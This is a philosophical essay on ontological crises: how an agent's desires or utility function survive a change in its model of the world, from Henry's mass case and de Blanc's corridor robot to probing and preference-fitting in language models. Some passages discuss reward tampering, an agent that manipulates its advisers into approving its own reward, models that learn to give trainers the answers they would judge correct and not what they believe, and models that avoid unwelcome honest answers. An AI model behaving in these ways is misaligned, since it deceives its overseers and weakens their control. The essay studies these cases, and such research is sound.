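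If we apply "near enough" too generously, every desire will have something real as its object. How much a replacement has to share with the original is vague, but some cases are clear. Molecular motion warms rooms and melts butter as people thought caloric did, and differs only in not being a fluid. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and artificial intelligence, describes aliens who obey a Hive Queen because they feel that she knows everything, and then begin to suspect that she doesn't. A Queen who merely knows a great deal could still issue commands worth obeying, so she is probably near enough. Tobias's god is a harder case. If we take away everything personal about the god, only the weather is left, and the weather can't be pleased. The nearest real thing may also be useless. The article suggests that electricity might be the closest thing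 to a caloric fluid, but filling a house with electricity wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted it to be warm.

We can sometimes tell what a person wanted without deciding what her words refer to. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) objects to theories on which "spirit possession" refers to the psychological disturbance that led people to use the phrase. He thinks it refers to nothing. Suppose a mother wants a priest to drive a spirit out of her son. If she would be just as glad for a doctor to cure him, she wants him well, whatever the phrase refers to.

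Losing one desire can also reveal others. One of the replies to *Ontological crisis in humans*, a 2012 post by Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong, considers someone who cares so much about pleasing God that nothing else could make up for displeasing him. Her other desires would hardly ever affect what she did, since her options would nearly always differ at least slightly in the chance of displeasing God. Once she stopped believing, those other desires would decide everything, and her conduct would change completely. An interpreter who had looked only at her earlier conduct might think that she had acquired new basic desires, though she may have had them all along.

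### Do people need rescuing?

Members of LessWrong call this kind of upheaval an ontological crisis. The forum's entry on the term gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear example. Dai disagrees in *Ontological crisis in humans*, arguing that a picture of the world with gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter differs little from one with only the last three, because the second is just the first with the number of gods set to zero. He thinks a severe crisis would be more like that of his imaginary robot, which collects loose change around a house. The robot's goals refer to coins and furniture. When a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics, the new model contains no coins for its goals to apply to, and the robot crashes.

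A commenter answered that it is much harder to deal with something that turns out to be unreal than with something that turns out not to be fundamental. This reply and the claim it answers both seem right. Tobias's picture of the world has barely changed, and he can still describe exactly what he used to want, but he can do nothing about it. The householder who learns about molecules has changed her picture far more, but she can still have a warm house. How much someone's picture of the world changes is therefore a poor guide to what happens to their desires. Whether anything in the world is close enough to what they wanted matters more.

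This also explains why learning physics changes people's everyday wants so little. Someone else told Dai that he had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms, and students don't lose their taste for music when they take a course in quantum mechanics. Dai thinks people never really change models. They keep the everyday one, with its people and solid objects, and use physics only for particular calculations. He may be right about how people manage, but a translation is available whether or not anyone makes it, because a certain arrangement of atoms does everything that an apple did in the everyday model, and nothing else comes close.

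One reply to Dai goes further, arguing that because the world produces our everyday model, anything we value in the model is already something we value in the world, through the process that connects them. That view would make translation easy, but it would also count a perfect wax apple as an apple, because the wax apple produces the same entry in the model.

Dai thinks the everyday model will fail in a future where people can have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. Suppose you want to live to see your grandchildren, and someone replaces you with two exact copies, one of which will die tomorrow. The copies are equally good candidates for being you, so your desire may be as unsettled as Henry's.

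Dai also takes seriously the possibility that there is no right way to restate our desires. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and so would want a principled translation, but evolution may have given us models too muddled to allow one. A commenter replied that we instead have too few requirements to single out one translation, which leaves many answers and no reason to prefer any of them. The reply describes Henry better, while Tobias, whose god nothing resembles, is the better example of Dai's worry. Bayesian Investor complains in *Ontological Crises* (2018) that writers usually pick cases in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Henry and Tobias are useful cases because the resolution people would want is not obvious.

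Arbital proposes that when something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value that in the same way. For example, if you loved warmth and learn that it is the motion of particles, you should love that motion. The article calls this "rescuing the utility function" and explicitly presents it as advice, not a description of what people do. Someone confused about warmth could become a person who values moving particles or a person who doesn't care about warmth at all. Both would be consistent, and neither would want to become the other, so consistency alone doesn't determine which the confused person should become.

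The rule is less simple when the valued thing splits. Arbital gives the example of people who valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, and suggests that both might inherit the value. They could then enjoy each in turn. Henry can't do this so easily, because his two magnitudes lead to different answers about the same pair of containers.

Arbital also describes someone who thought that goodness was whatever God commanded. Once she stops believing in God, she could despair, look for the nearest thing to a God to obey, or go back to the feelings she had before she adopted the theory and apply them to the world as she now sees it. The article recommends going back, since her theory rested on a mistake about the facts. This makes sense for Tobias if he first feared the sea and only later explained his fear by a god. But we shouldn't always discard what we came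 to want through a mistake. As the article says, Christian theology seems to have helped produce the movement against slavery. Suppose someone came to hate slavery because she believed that God made all souls equal, but would go on hating it without that belief. Her desire no longer depends on the mistake, so its origin gives her no reason to give it up.

### Choosing a reading

Henry still has to take one of the containers. If we also offered him a container at rest with a mass of 1.3 kg, he should take it, because it has more mass than A or B on either reading. An agent whose desire is indeterminate can act on whatever all the best readings agree about, and that is often enough to decide what to do.

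When the readings disagree, he might give each a weight. If he weights relativistic mass by w and rest mass by 1 − w, B is worth 1 + 0.25w and A is worth 1.2, so he should choose B only if w is more than 0.8. But these weights are not probabilities, because there is no fact about which reading is true. They are a choice about what to care about, and it is hard to see what would make one set of weights correct. The calculation also works only because both masses are measured in kilograms.

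He could pick a reading, as long as he doesn't keep changing it. Suppose he owns A. On Monday he goes by relativistic mass and swaps A for B. On Tuesday he goes by rest mass and swaps B for a 1.1 kg container at rest. Each swap was reasonable on the reading he used that day, but together they left him with less mass than he started with on either reading.

Papineau recommends something similar for words. He thinks that vague scientific definitions are usually harmless, since they still pick out only one thing, and that when they don't, we should tighten them. A physicist who decides to use "mass" only for rest mass doesn't have to pretend that the word already meant that.

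Suppose that Henry tosses a coin, it lands heads, and he goes by rest mass for the rest of his life. The toss gave him a definite desire that he had not had before, because in 1850 he was disposed to go either way, depending on the coin. A whole-life interpreter might conclude instead that he had wanted rest mass since 1850, since a single U that values rest mass fits everything he ever chose. But if the coin had landed tails, the same interpreter would conclude that he had wanted relativistic mass since 1850, although Henry would have been exactly the same until the toss.

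Sometimes a person instead discovers which one he wanted. Henry might hear from a teacher that, on one definition of mass, he could add to his collection by boarding a train. He might be appalled, because he had loved that a thing kept its mass whatever anyone did. If he would have reacted this way whichever teacher he had heard first, he would be discovering that he had wanted rest mass all along.

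## Agents with a utility function over an explicit model

Unlike Henry, some artificial agents contain a list of their utilities that we can read, because a programmer has written down the possible states of the world and assigned a number to each. We still have to interpret such an agent if it finds a better model with different states, because its old numbers no longer apply to anything.

Peter de Blanc set out this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In one of his examples, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how the atoms there move. When the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms at all, so the agent can't tell how good any state is until something translates its goal.

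We could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, since the possible sequences of inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. De Blanc rejected this because people who build agents care about changes in the world. An input such as a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and an agent might tamper with it.

### A corridor with five places

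De Blanc's own method applies to finite state models, whose states the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to its next state, and that state produces a signal. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of each next state given the current one, and a table A gives the probability of each signal in each state. The old and new models must have the same actions and signals.

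In his example, a robot believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth place has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

The method translates the utilities with a map, φ, from new places to old ones. For each new place, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old place. The new utility is an average:

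U₁(new place) = Σ φ(old place | new place) × U₀(old place), summed over the old places.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states. He also wanted models with nearly the same structure to match nearly one to one. He therefore added a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and required each model to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, we translate the new state into old states with φ, take the action in the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. This should give an answer close to the new model's own prediction. The same should be true in the other direction, and the signals should also agree.

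He measured the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities, q, approximates another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q), summed over the possible outcomes.

This is 0 when p and q agree, and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. For two tables, D is the sum of the divergences for every starting state. The best φ and ψ are the ones that make the following total as small as possible, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one:

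Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

We read each product from right to left, so ψT₀ˣφ means "apply φ, take action x in the old model, then apply ψ". De Blanc searched for the minimum by starting from random maps and improving them a little at a time. The search sometimes stopped at different maps, and this was the best φ from ten runs:

| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 | New utility |
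|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ends of the old corridor match the ends of the longer one, and the middle place in the longer corridor is about equally similar to the second and third places in the old one. The robot should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

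The simulation is imperfect. Suppose the robot moves right from the new third place to the fourth. In the old model, φ puts it in the old second or third place, and the move takes it to the old third or fourth. The map ψ sends the old third place to the new fourth with a probability of 0.715, so the simulation gives the right answer a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36. This adds ln(1 ÷ 0.36), or about 1.02, to the total.

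The signals are the main reason the ends of the old model match the ends of the new one. Suppose we mapped the new fourth place onto the old fourth place, so that the robot would be content one step short of the wall. The error would be infinite, because the old fourth place always gives the right-end signal and the new fourth place never does.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader asked why de Blanc chose this asymmetric measure. The asymmetry affects the result because the measure penalizes a simulation heavily for ruling out what happens and only mildly for allowing what doesn't, so it favours maps that spread probability over more outcomes. Another reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm when changing one's world model raises so many hard philosophical problems.

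That worry is easier to see with a different goal. Suppose the programmer had given the four places utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that every step to the right was worth the same. The map turns these into 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, so a step in the middle of the corridor is worth about half as much as a step next to either wall. The robot would therefore prefer a coin toss between the third and fifth places to being in the fourth for certain, whereas with five evenly spaced utilities it would be indifferent. De Blanc's method produces the uneven utilities, but nothing the robot did in its old corridor supports them over evenly spaced ones.

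### What the robot wanted

An interpreter who follows Lewis would ask what the fourth state is before deciding what the robot wants. The programmer could have given that state any name, so the interpreter would identify it by which actions lead to it and which signals come with it. De Blanc made the same assumption when he required φ to ignore names, so his method treats the states of a model much as functionalists treat states of mind.

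The method also has a limit that we would expect from Lewis's swaps. Suppose the corridor led at random, equally often, to one of two side rooms that looked the same from inside, and the programmer valued only the northern one. If φ exchanged the two rooms, the total error would not change, so the robot couldn't use the method to determine which room in its new model was the valuable one.

In the corridor itself, at least three desires fit the robot before the discovery. It might want to be at the right end, to be in the fourth place from the left, or to see the right-end signal. In a four-place corridor, these always occur together. To tell these desires apart, we can ask what the robot would do if it knew that one outcome could occur without the others. Suppose it starts at the left end each time.

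| What the robot wants | It knows there are five places | It knows there are five places, and that someone has hung a copy of the right-end marker at the left end |
|---|---|---|
| To be at the right end | Moves right until the signal comes, and keeps pushing against the wall | The same |
| To be in the fourth place | Moves right three times, then keeps stepping away and coming back | The same |
| To see the right-end signal | Moves right until the signal comes, and keeps pushing against the wall | Stays where it is, pushing left |

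The robot that wants the fourth place can stand still only by pushing against a wall. The fourth place had a wall beside it in the old corridor but no longer does, so the robot has to keep moving.

The tests work only if the robot knows about the changes. Suppose it still believes the corridor has four places but thinks its wheels may slip. In the longer corridor, it moves right three times, sees no signal, concludes that its wheels slipped, and moves right again. It ends up at the right wall. This doesn't show that it wanted the right end, because a robot that wanted the fourth place would do the same, thinking it had reached the fourth place.

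Signals are particularly hard to separate from what they stand for when an agent learns its goal from them. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that if we send an agent a large reward to show that we are satisfied with something, it may conclude that we were satisfied by the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. This makes it hard for the agent to find out what we want, but an interpreter studying what the agent wants can still ask what it would do if it could get the reward in some other way.

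### States of a model or ways the world could be

So far we have assumed that the robot's desire was about the corridor, but on the representational reading, utility attaches to the states of a model. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that a system that models its surroundings has to express its goals in the same categories as the model, so if the model changes, the goals must change too. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) likewise holds that goals "are relative to ontology". On this reading, the right end and the fourth place were one state with one utility before the discovery, so there was no fact about which of them the robot wanted. A translation gives it a desire about the longer corridor that it didn't have before.

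On the realist reading, the utility function ranks ways the world could be, and the model is only the agent's evidence about which of these is actual. Lewis's P and U work this way. The robot's U ranked corridors with five places even when its P gave them no probability, and a translation is an attempt to find that ranking. Pärnpuu notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, similarly describes the designer's task as making the agent keep pursuing the same external facts as its representation of the world changes.

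An agent can run into trouble even if its designer tries to build in the realist reading by giving it one enormous model from the start. The designer's hope is that the agent's probabilities and utilities will cover the same states, and that it will never have to replace them. *Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, describes an agent with unlimited computing power that has to make as much diamond as possible. The agent considers every possible universe made of classical atoms, which have no parts, and counts the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, but then it sees the results of quantum experiments.

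The agent never stops believing in atoms, because all its hypotheses include them. The simplest atomic universe that explains the experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent therefore believes in this computer and tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation. It avoids a crisis, but its programmers would get the diamonds they wanted only by accident.

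*Ontology identification* points out that we could also describe this agent as believing in quarks, as we do, but caring only about diamond made of fundamental carbon. Suppose it gives worlds made of quarks a probability of 0.999 whatever it does, and values all of them at 5. They add 4.995 to the expected utility of every option, so its choices depend entirely on the remaining 0.001, and it will do exactly what it would have done if it had given those worlds no probability. The same choices therefore fit either an absurd belief with an ordinary desire or ordinary beliefs with a very strange desire. Under the second description, the agent resembles the Tobias who still wants to please his god and acts on the slight chance that the god exists.

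The program has separate parts for probability and utility, so we might try to decide by looking inside. The probability part includes no quarks, which supports the first description. But we can't confirm this by giving the agent better hypotheses and leaving its utility function alone, because that function counts atoms of a certain type, and a model made only of quarks wouldn't list any. So the program settles what the agent believes but not how it would value a diamond made of quarks.

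People would say that a carbon atom has turned out to be a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would carry on wanting diamonds. The article calls this step utility rebinding, and says that nobody has a formula for it. One suggestion is to give the agent a description to look for in each new model, instead of a fixed list of states. For diamond, the description might be things bound to four others of the same kind in a certain pattern. This is like Lewis's account of theoretical terms, but it leaves choices like Henry's. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old goal didn't specify whether a diamond made of it counts.

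The danger is smaller if the goal never mentioned the bottom level. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that our values can survive radical changes in our knowledge of the low level because we don't define them there. This is how the householder kept her desire for a warm house. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* goes further and rejects assigning utilities to complete worlds. It starts from Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, in which an agent values propositions that it can think about, whether they concern tables or quarks. A review printed with the article replies that this is at best a hint of a solution, because the theory doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions or how it revises their values after observations. The robot could have thought about the right end of the corridor without thinking about whole worlds, but we would still need to know whether that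 thought was also about the fourth place.

### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that we can't infer people's preferences from behaviour alone. Armstrong has also worked on a more general version of the problem, which he calls model splintering. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he says that it happens when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. His example from physics is the disappearance of the ether.

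*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, discusses the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always went together. A police robot with this definition would now arrest heart surgeons for stopping patients' hearts during transplants. The paper also describes agents trained on a computer game where the coin was always on the right. When testers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and go to the right.

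In *Model splintering formalism*, Armstrong defines a model as a set of features, a set of environments (combinations of features that the model covers) and a probability distribution over the environments. A new model refines an old one if we can match every old environment with at least one new one and the new model predicts the old environments at least as well. Suppose R is a reward on the old environments. A refactoring of R is a reward on the new environments that gives each matched environment the same value as R gives its old counterpart. The refinement splinters R if R has no natural refactoring or more than one.

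In the old model of death, people either had a beating heart and a working brain or had neither. The new model includes a patient on the operating table with a working brain and no heartbeat, who matches nothing in the old one. A reward for preventing stopped hearts and a reward for preventing brain death are the same in all the old cases but differ in hers. Both are natural ways to extend the old reward, so it has splintered. If the definition didn't require naturalness, every reward would splinter, since we can always make an exception for one patient. Armstrong leaves open how to measure naturalness, so his definition has the same gap as Lewis's default rule.

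He later proposed a way for an agent to notice splintering, in *Reward splintering for AI design*. Each possible reward r gets a weight f(r), which is higher the better r matches the known examples and the simpler it is. Let m(r) be the most that the agent could expect to score on r if it tried only to maximise r. The measure is

Σ f(r) × m(r) − m(Σ f(r) × r).

It compares what the agent could get by pursuing each reward separately with what it could get by pursuing their mixture.

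For the robot, we can give a weight of one half each to being at the right end and being in the fourth place, and score each by the proportion of time the robot spends there. With four places, the robot can score 1 on both at once, so the measure is 1 − 1 = 0. With five places, it can score 1 on the right end but only 0.5 on the fourth place, because it has to keep stepping away. The first term is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Its best score on the mixture is 0.5, so the measure rises to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

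Armstrong suggests that an agent that detects splintering should become cautious or ask for advice. One cautious rule is to maximize the lower of the two scores. Under this rule, the robot would step back and forth between the fourth and fifth places forever, spending half its time in each. That is a sensible hedge if we don't know which place matters, but it would be odd to say that the robot had wanted to do this all along.

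Other methods deal with changes in which the old goal remains clear. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation, which recovers the old model's numbers from the new model's by multiplying and adding. Suppose a warehouse robot used to count crates and now counts wooden and plastic crates separately. The two new numbers always add up to the old one, so a utility of 3 per crate becomes 3 for each wooden crate and 3 for each plastic one. This works because the old count was correct, only less detailed. We can't apply it to the patient on the operating table until we decide whether the old model would have counted her as dead. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* avoids translation by limiting the kinds of reward an agent can have. Natural latents can guarantee that a new model can express an old concept, but not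 that the agent's goal was about that concept.

### Deciding without any later behaviour

These methods are for an agent, or a designer, who has to decide what the agent will do next. An interpreter has an easier job, because they can see what the agent does after its beliefs change. We worked out what Agnes had wanted partly by seeing what she did after she lost her faith. The robot can't use this kind of evidence, because it needs its new utilities before it can choose. If it tried to predict its own choice, it would have to know how it was going to translate its goal, which is what it is trying to decide.

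Watching and waiting wouldn't help the designer either. A whole-life interpreter would conclude that the robot had always wanted whatever came out best under the map she gave it, no matter which map she chose. Henry's coin toss raised the same problem.

Lewis's condition of fit covers evidence that never comes, so it might break the circle, depending on how the agent works. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could specify utilities for one model and have a rule translate them to all the others. From its first day, the robot would then be disposed to go to the right end if it got evidence of a fifth place. An interpreter could say that it wanted the right end, and the robot could find out what to do by running the rule, without predicting its own behavior.

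The rule could still go wrong, because de Blanc's search starts from random maps and sometimes stops at a poor one. Suppose nine out of ten robots of this make end up at the right wall, and the tenth paces around the middle of the corridor. If we treat the tenth as Lewis treated the defective calculator, it wanted the right end and made a mistake. But if half the robots ended up in each place, and each could have gone either way depending on its random starting map, we would have no reason to call either result a mistake. The robots' desire would be indeterminate, even though each then acted on a definite one.

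If the robot has no rule for translating its goal, its earlier dispositions settle much less about what it wanted. If it made up for a slipping wheel, we could rule out a desire simply to make three moves to the right. By giving it a faulty camera, we could find out whether it cares about the place or the signal. But in its old model the right end and the fourth place are the same state, so nothing it can learn within that model will make it treat them differently. Suppose it is certain that its wheels never slip. If it moves right three times and still sees no signal, it has observed something that has zero probability in its model, and conditionalising on that would mean dividing by zero. The program might stop, or it might do something that depends on an accidental detail of its code. That behaviour would result from a fault, so it would be poor evidence of what the robot had wanted.

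De Blanc also suggests using a single model in which only some states have utilities and letting the agent generalise to the rest. This avoids changing models, but the circularity remains because the agent still needs a way of generalising. If it already has one, its dispositions settle what it wants. Otherwise, someone has to give it one, and they can't find the right one by studying the agent.

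A designer can consult her own wishes instead. Arbital suggests that someone confused by a discovery should imagine having grown up knowing the truth, and ask what she would then have valued. The programmer can ask what she would have written if she had known that the corridor had five places. If she put a 1 beside the fourth place because the robot was supposed to open a door in the right-hand wall, then she wanted the right end. That is a fact about her, not the robot, and it was true before the robot did anything.

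Her answer could also depend on how someone phrased the question, as Henry's choice depended on which teacher he heard first. An agent that asks for advice can exploit this. Armstrong considers an agent that could ask either of two questions, knowing that the answers would lead to very different rewards. By choosing the question, it would choose its own reward and get people to approve it. He proposes training it on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but it might eventually be able to predict, and so control, the answers to honest questions too. It would then have to extend the reward by its own judgement. *Ontology identification* adds that the agent might not know whom to ask, if it had learned to think of its programmers as things made of carbon atoms and could now find only quantum fields.

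## Language models

The corridor robot's programmer wrote down how much each place was worth, but nobody does this for a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a very large network of simple calculating units. Its developers start with arbitrary connection strengths, called weights, and adjust them little by little until the network predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Then they adjust the weights further so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. If the resulting model wants anything, its code contains no table of those wants for a method like de Blanc's to translate, so an interpreter has to start from scratch, as with Karl.

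### Starting from the computation

Davidson's interpreter has only the speaker's behaviour to go on, and Lewis's has all the physical facts. Chalmers would start from the computational facts (the algorithm a system runs and the state it is in) and any relevant facts about its surroundings. For a language model, these include its weights, inputs and outputs, training history, and activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text.

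Interpreting a language model from its computation uses facts about the inside of the agent, which Davidson's version does not. It differs from Lewis's version mostly by leaving out facts such as the temperature of the chips. Interpretation becomes a practical task, because engineers can know nearly everything about a model's computation. They can also replay a conversation with one sentence changed and see what the model would have done, whereas with people we can mostly only guess.

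Chalmers hopes that researchers will build a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. To fill in such a log, we need principles that connect computation with content. Chalmers finds two main kinds in the philosophical literature. According to information principles, a state's content depends on what causes it, so a state represents cats if cats usually cause it. According to use principles, the content depends on the state's effects, so a state represents cats if it makes the system talk about cats or look for them.

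One experiment he discusses combines both. Researchers trained a network on the moves of Othello games without showing it a board. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to work out from the network's activations which squares held black tiles and which held white ones. The probe did this well, so the activations carried information about the board. When the researchers altered the activations so that a black tile registered as white, the network's moves suited a white tile, so the network was also using that information.

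Wants are harder to find with probes than beliefs are. To train a probe for beliefs, researchers need examples they have already labelled as true or false. To train one for wants, they would need examples of what the model wants and doesn't want, which nobody can supply without first interpreting the model. Other methods find activations that correspond to a concept, such as war, but they don't show whether the model expects a war or is trying to start one.

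### Do they have attitudes at all?

Some people think of a language model as a library, which passes on what human authors meant without meaning anything itself. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show that this view can cover even a new sentence, which may get its meaning from the human sentences it derives from. But models sometimes invent a name for something new and keep using it for that thing. No human author used the name that way, so the model can't have inherited its reference. One explanation is that the model intends to refer to the thing. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an interpretationist can easily accept this if it explains the model's behaviour well, because interpretationism doesn't require the model to be conscious or have any particular inner structure.

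In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet the main conditions that philosophers have proposed for having internal representations. But belief and desire also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these less clear. They find it most favourable in game-like settings, where models make choices with definite payoffs, but conclude that it doesn't yet settle the question.

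Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argued that Lewis's constraints leave too much open. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argues for the stronger conclusion that a language model's outputs mean nothing, however useful they are. In one of its examples, a woman called Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most of us would say that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all words depend on intentions in this way, since any string of letters could mean anything, and a speaker's intentions settle which conventions she is following. They argue that language models lack such intentions, partly because training on text gives a model no information about the things that words refer to.

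The claim about Sita is convincing, but an interpretationist would dispute the claim about models. Suppose that a model writes the sentence about the bat, and we ask how to get the thing out. If it recommends gloves and a cardboard box, and says much the same however we ask, we have the kind of evidence that would persuade us that Sita meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the advice is only more text, which needs interpreting too. That is true, but Sita's answers also need interpreting. As with Martians, though, we know much less about what is normal for language models than about what is normal for people. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing attitudes to a model, but it doesn't show that the model has none. Also, some models don't learn only from text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point to models that take in images and to one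 that controls a robot.

Chalmers suggests avoiding the dispute by defining broader notions of goal and model that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat aims at a certain temperature in some sense, though few people think it has a mind. We can then ask whether a system's goals, in this broader sense, persist when its model of the world changes.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that even if we could read a model's attitudes directly from its activations, we would still need to look at its behaviour to distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason from this in court, without believing it. Beliefs stay the same from one setting to another and respond to evidence, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. If a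 probe finds a statement marked as true while a model is drafting the defence, we can't tell which attitude the model has. We need to see whether the model still relies on the statement when asked, for example, whom to trust with someone's savings.

They also warn that probes can reflect the researcher's concepts instead of the model's. In the Othello work, the results depended heavily on whether researchers probed for which squares held black pieces or which held pieces belonging to the player about to move. An early probe for truth failed on sentences containing negations, so it hadn't detected truth in general.

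Behavioural evidence also has limits. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a model that receives weather measurements and answers questions about the weather. Its trainers reward correct answers, but they have no measurements of sunshine. The model may learn to report what it believes, or it may learn to give whatever answer the trainers would judge correct. Both habits produce the same answers wherever the trainers can check, just as the right end and the fourth place coincided in the robot's old corridor. Friedl and colleagues prove that training with feedback that depends only on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is never wrong. So we need both internal and behavioural evidence. Internal evidence may distinguish between interpretations that fit the same behaviour, but only behaviour in varied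 settings can show what an internal state does.

### What a capable agent must know

In some cases we can work out part of an agent's picture of the world from its success at achieving goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for an agent that takes instructions. They assume that the world has finitely many states, the agent always sees the current state, any state can be reached from any other, and the chance of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, where n is more than 1, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

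Under these assumptions, we can estimate the true probability P of any such move just by setting the agent goals and watching what it does. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent can handle goals of 51 steps. The error is at most 0.1 if the agent is as good as any agent could be, and at most about 0.14 if it is only half as likely to succeed as the best agent. So even an agent that often fails at long tasks must know a good deal about its world.

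The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a gate on some tries and not on others. We ask the agent to choose between opening the gate at most six times in ten tries and opening it more than six times, and it chooses more than six. When we change the number to seven, it chooses at most seven. If the agent always takes the option it thinks more likely, it must believe the lever works on between about 65 and 74 per cent of tries. The agent never told us a probability, and there may be no single place in it where the number is stored.

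The method fails for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about these probabilities.

This result contributes to radical interpretation because it requires only that the agent be competent, not that it be rational. But it takes the agent's goal as given, whereas inverse reinforcement learning takes the model of the world as given and infers the goal. Lewis had to find both. With a chatbot, we know what we told it to do, but not necessarily what it wants. The theorem also describes the world in states that the interpreter has chosen, so we can't use it to determine whether the agent thinks in terms of caloric or molecules. And because a competent agent has to be nearly right about its world, we can't use the theorem to recover badly mistaken beliefs, which are often what we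 need to know about someone who later changes their mind.

### Fitting utilities to choices

To find out what models want, several groups have asked them to choose between outcomes and then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, repeating the questions and presenting the pairs in both orders. They assumed that each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then

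Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, a model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

The larger a model was, the better its choices fitted this description. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the rankings were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked outcomes as if about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

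Mazeika and colleagues call these numbers utilities, but they correspond to D(p), which mixes beliefs with basic desires, rather than to Lewis's U. The statement that a Democrat wins the American presidency in 2028 leaves almost everything else about the world open, so how much a model values it depends on what the model expects to come with it. The results support this reading. Larger models valued a Democratic victory at roughly the average of their values for each possible candidate's winning, weighted by how likely each was. In small invented stories, they valued a starting situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending, and this effect disappeared when the stories' probabilities were unrealistic. These are derived desires, so we can't infer directly from the ranking of lives that GPT-4o cares less about Americans for their own sake. If it takes the news that people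 in some country were saved as a sign of something else, such as a disaster there, the ranking partly reflects that expectation.

In these experiments the models only had to say what they preferred. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, whichever task they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues think that training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing dull work. They also had to correct for several models' tendency to favour an option because of where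 it appeared on the page.

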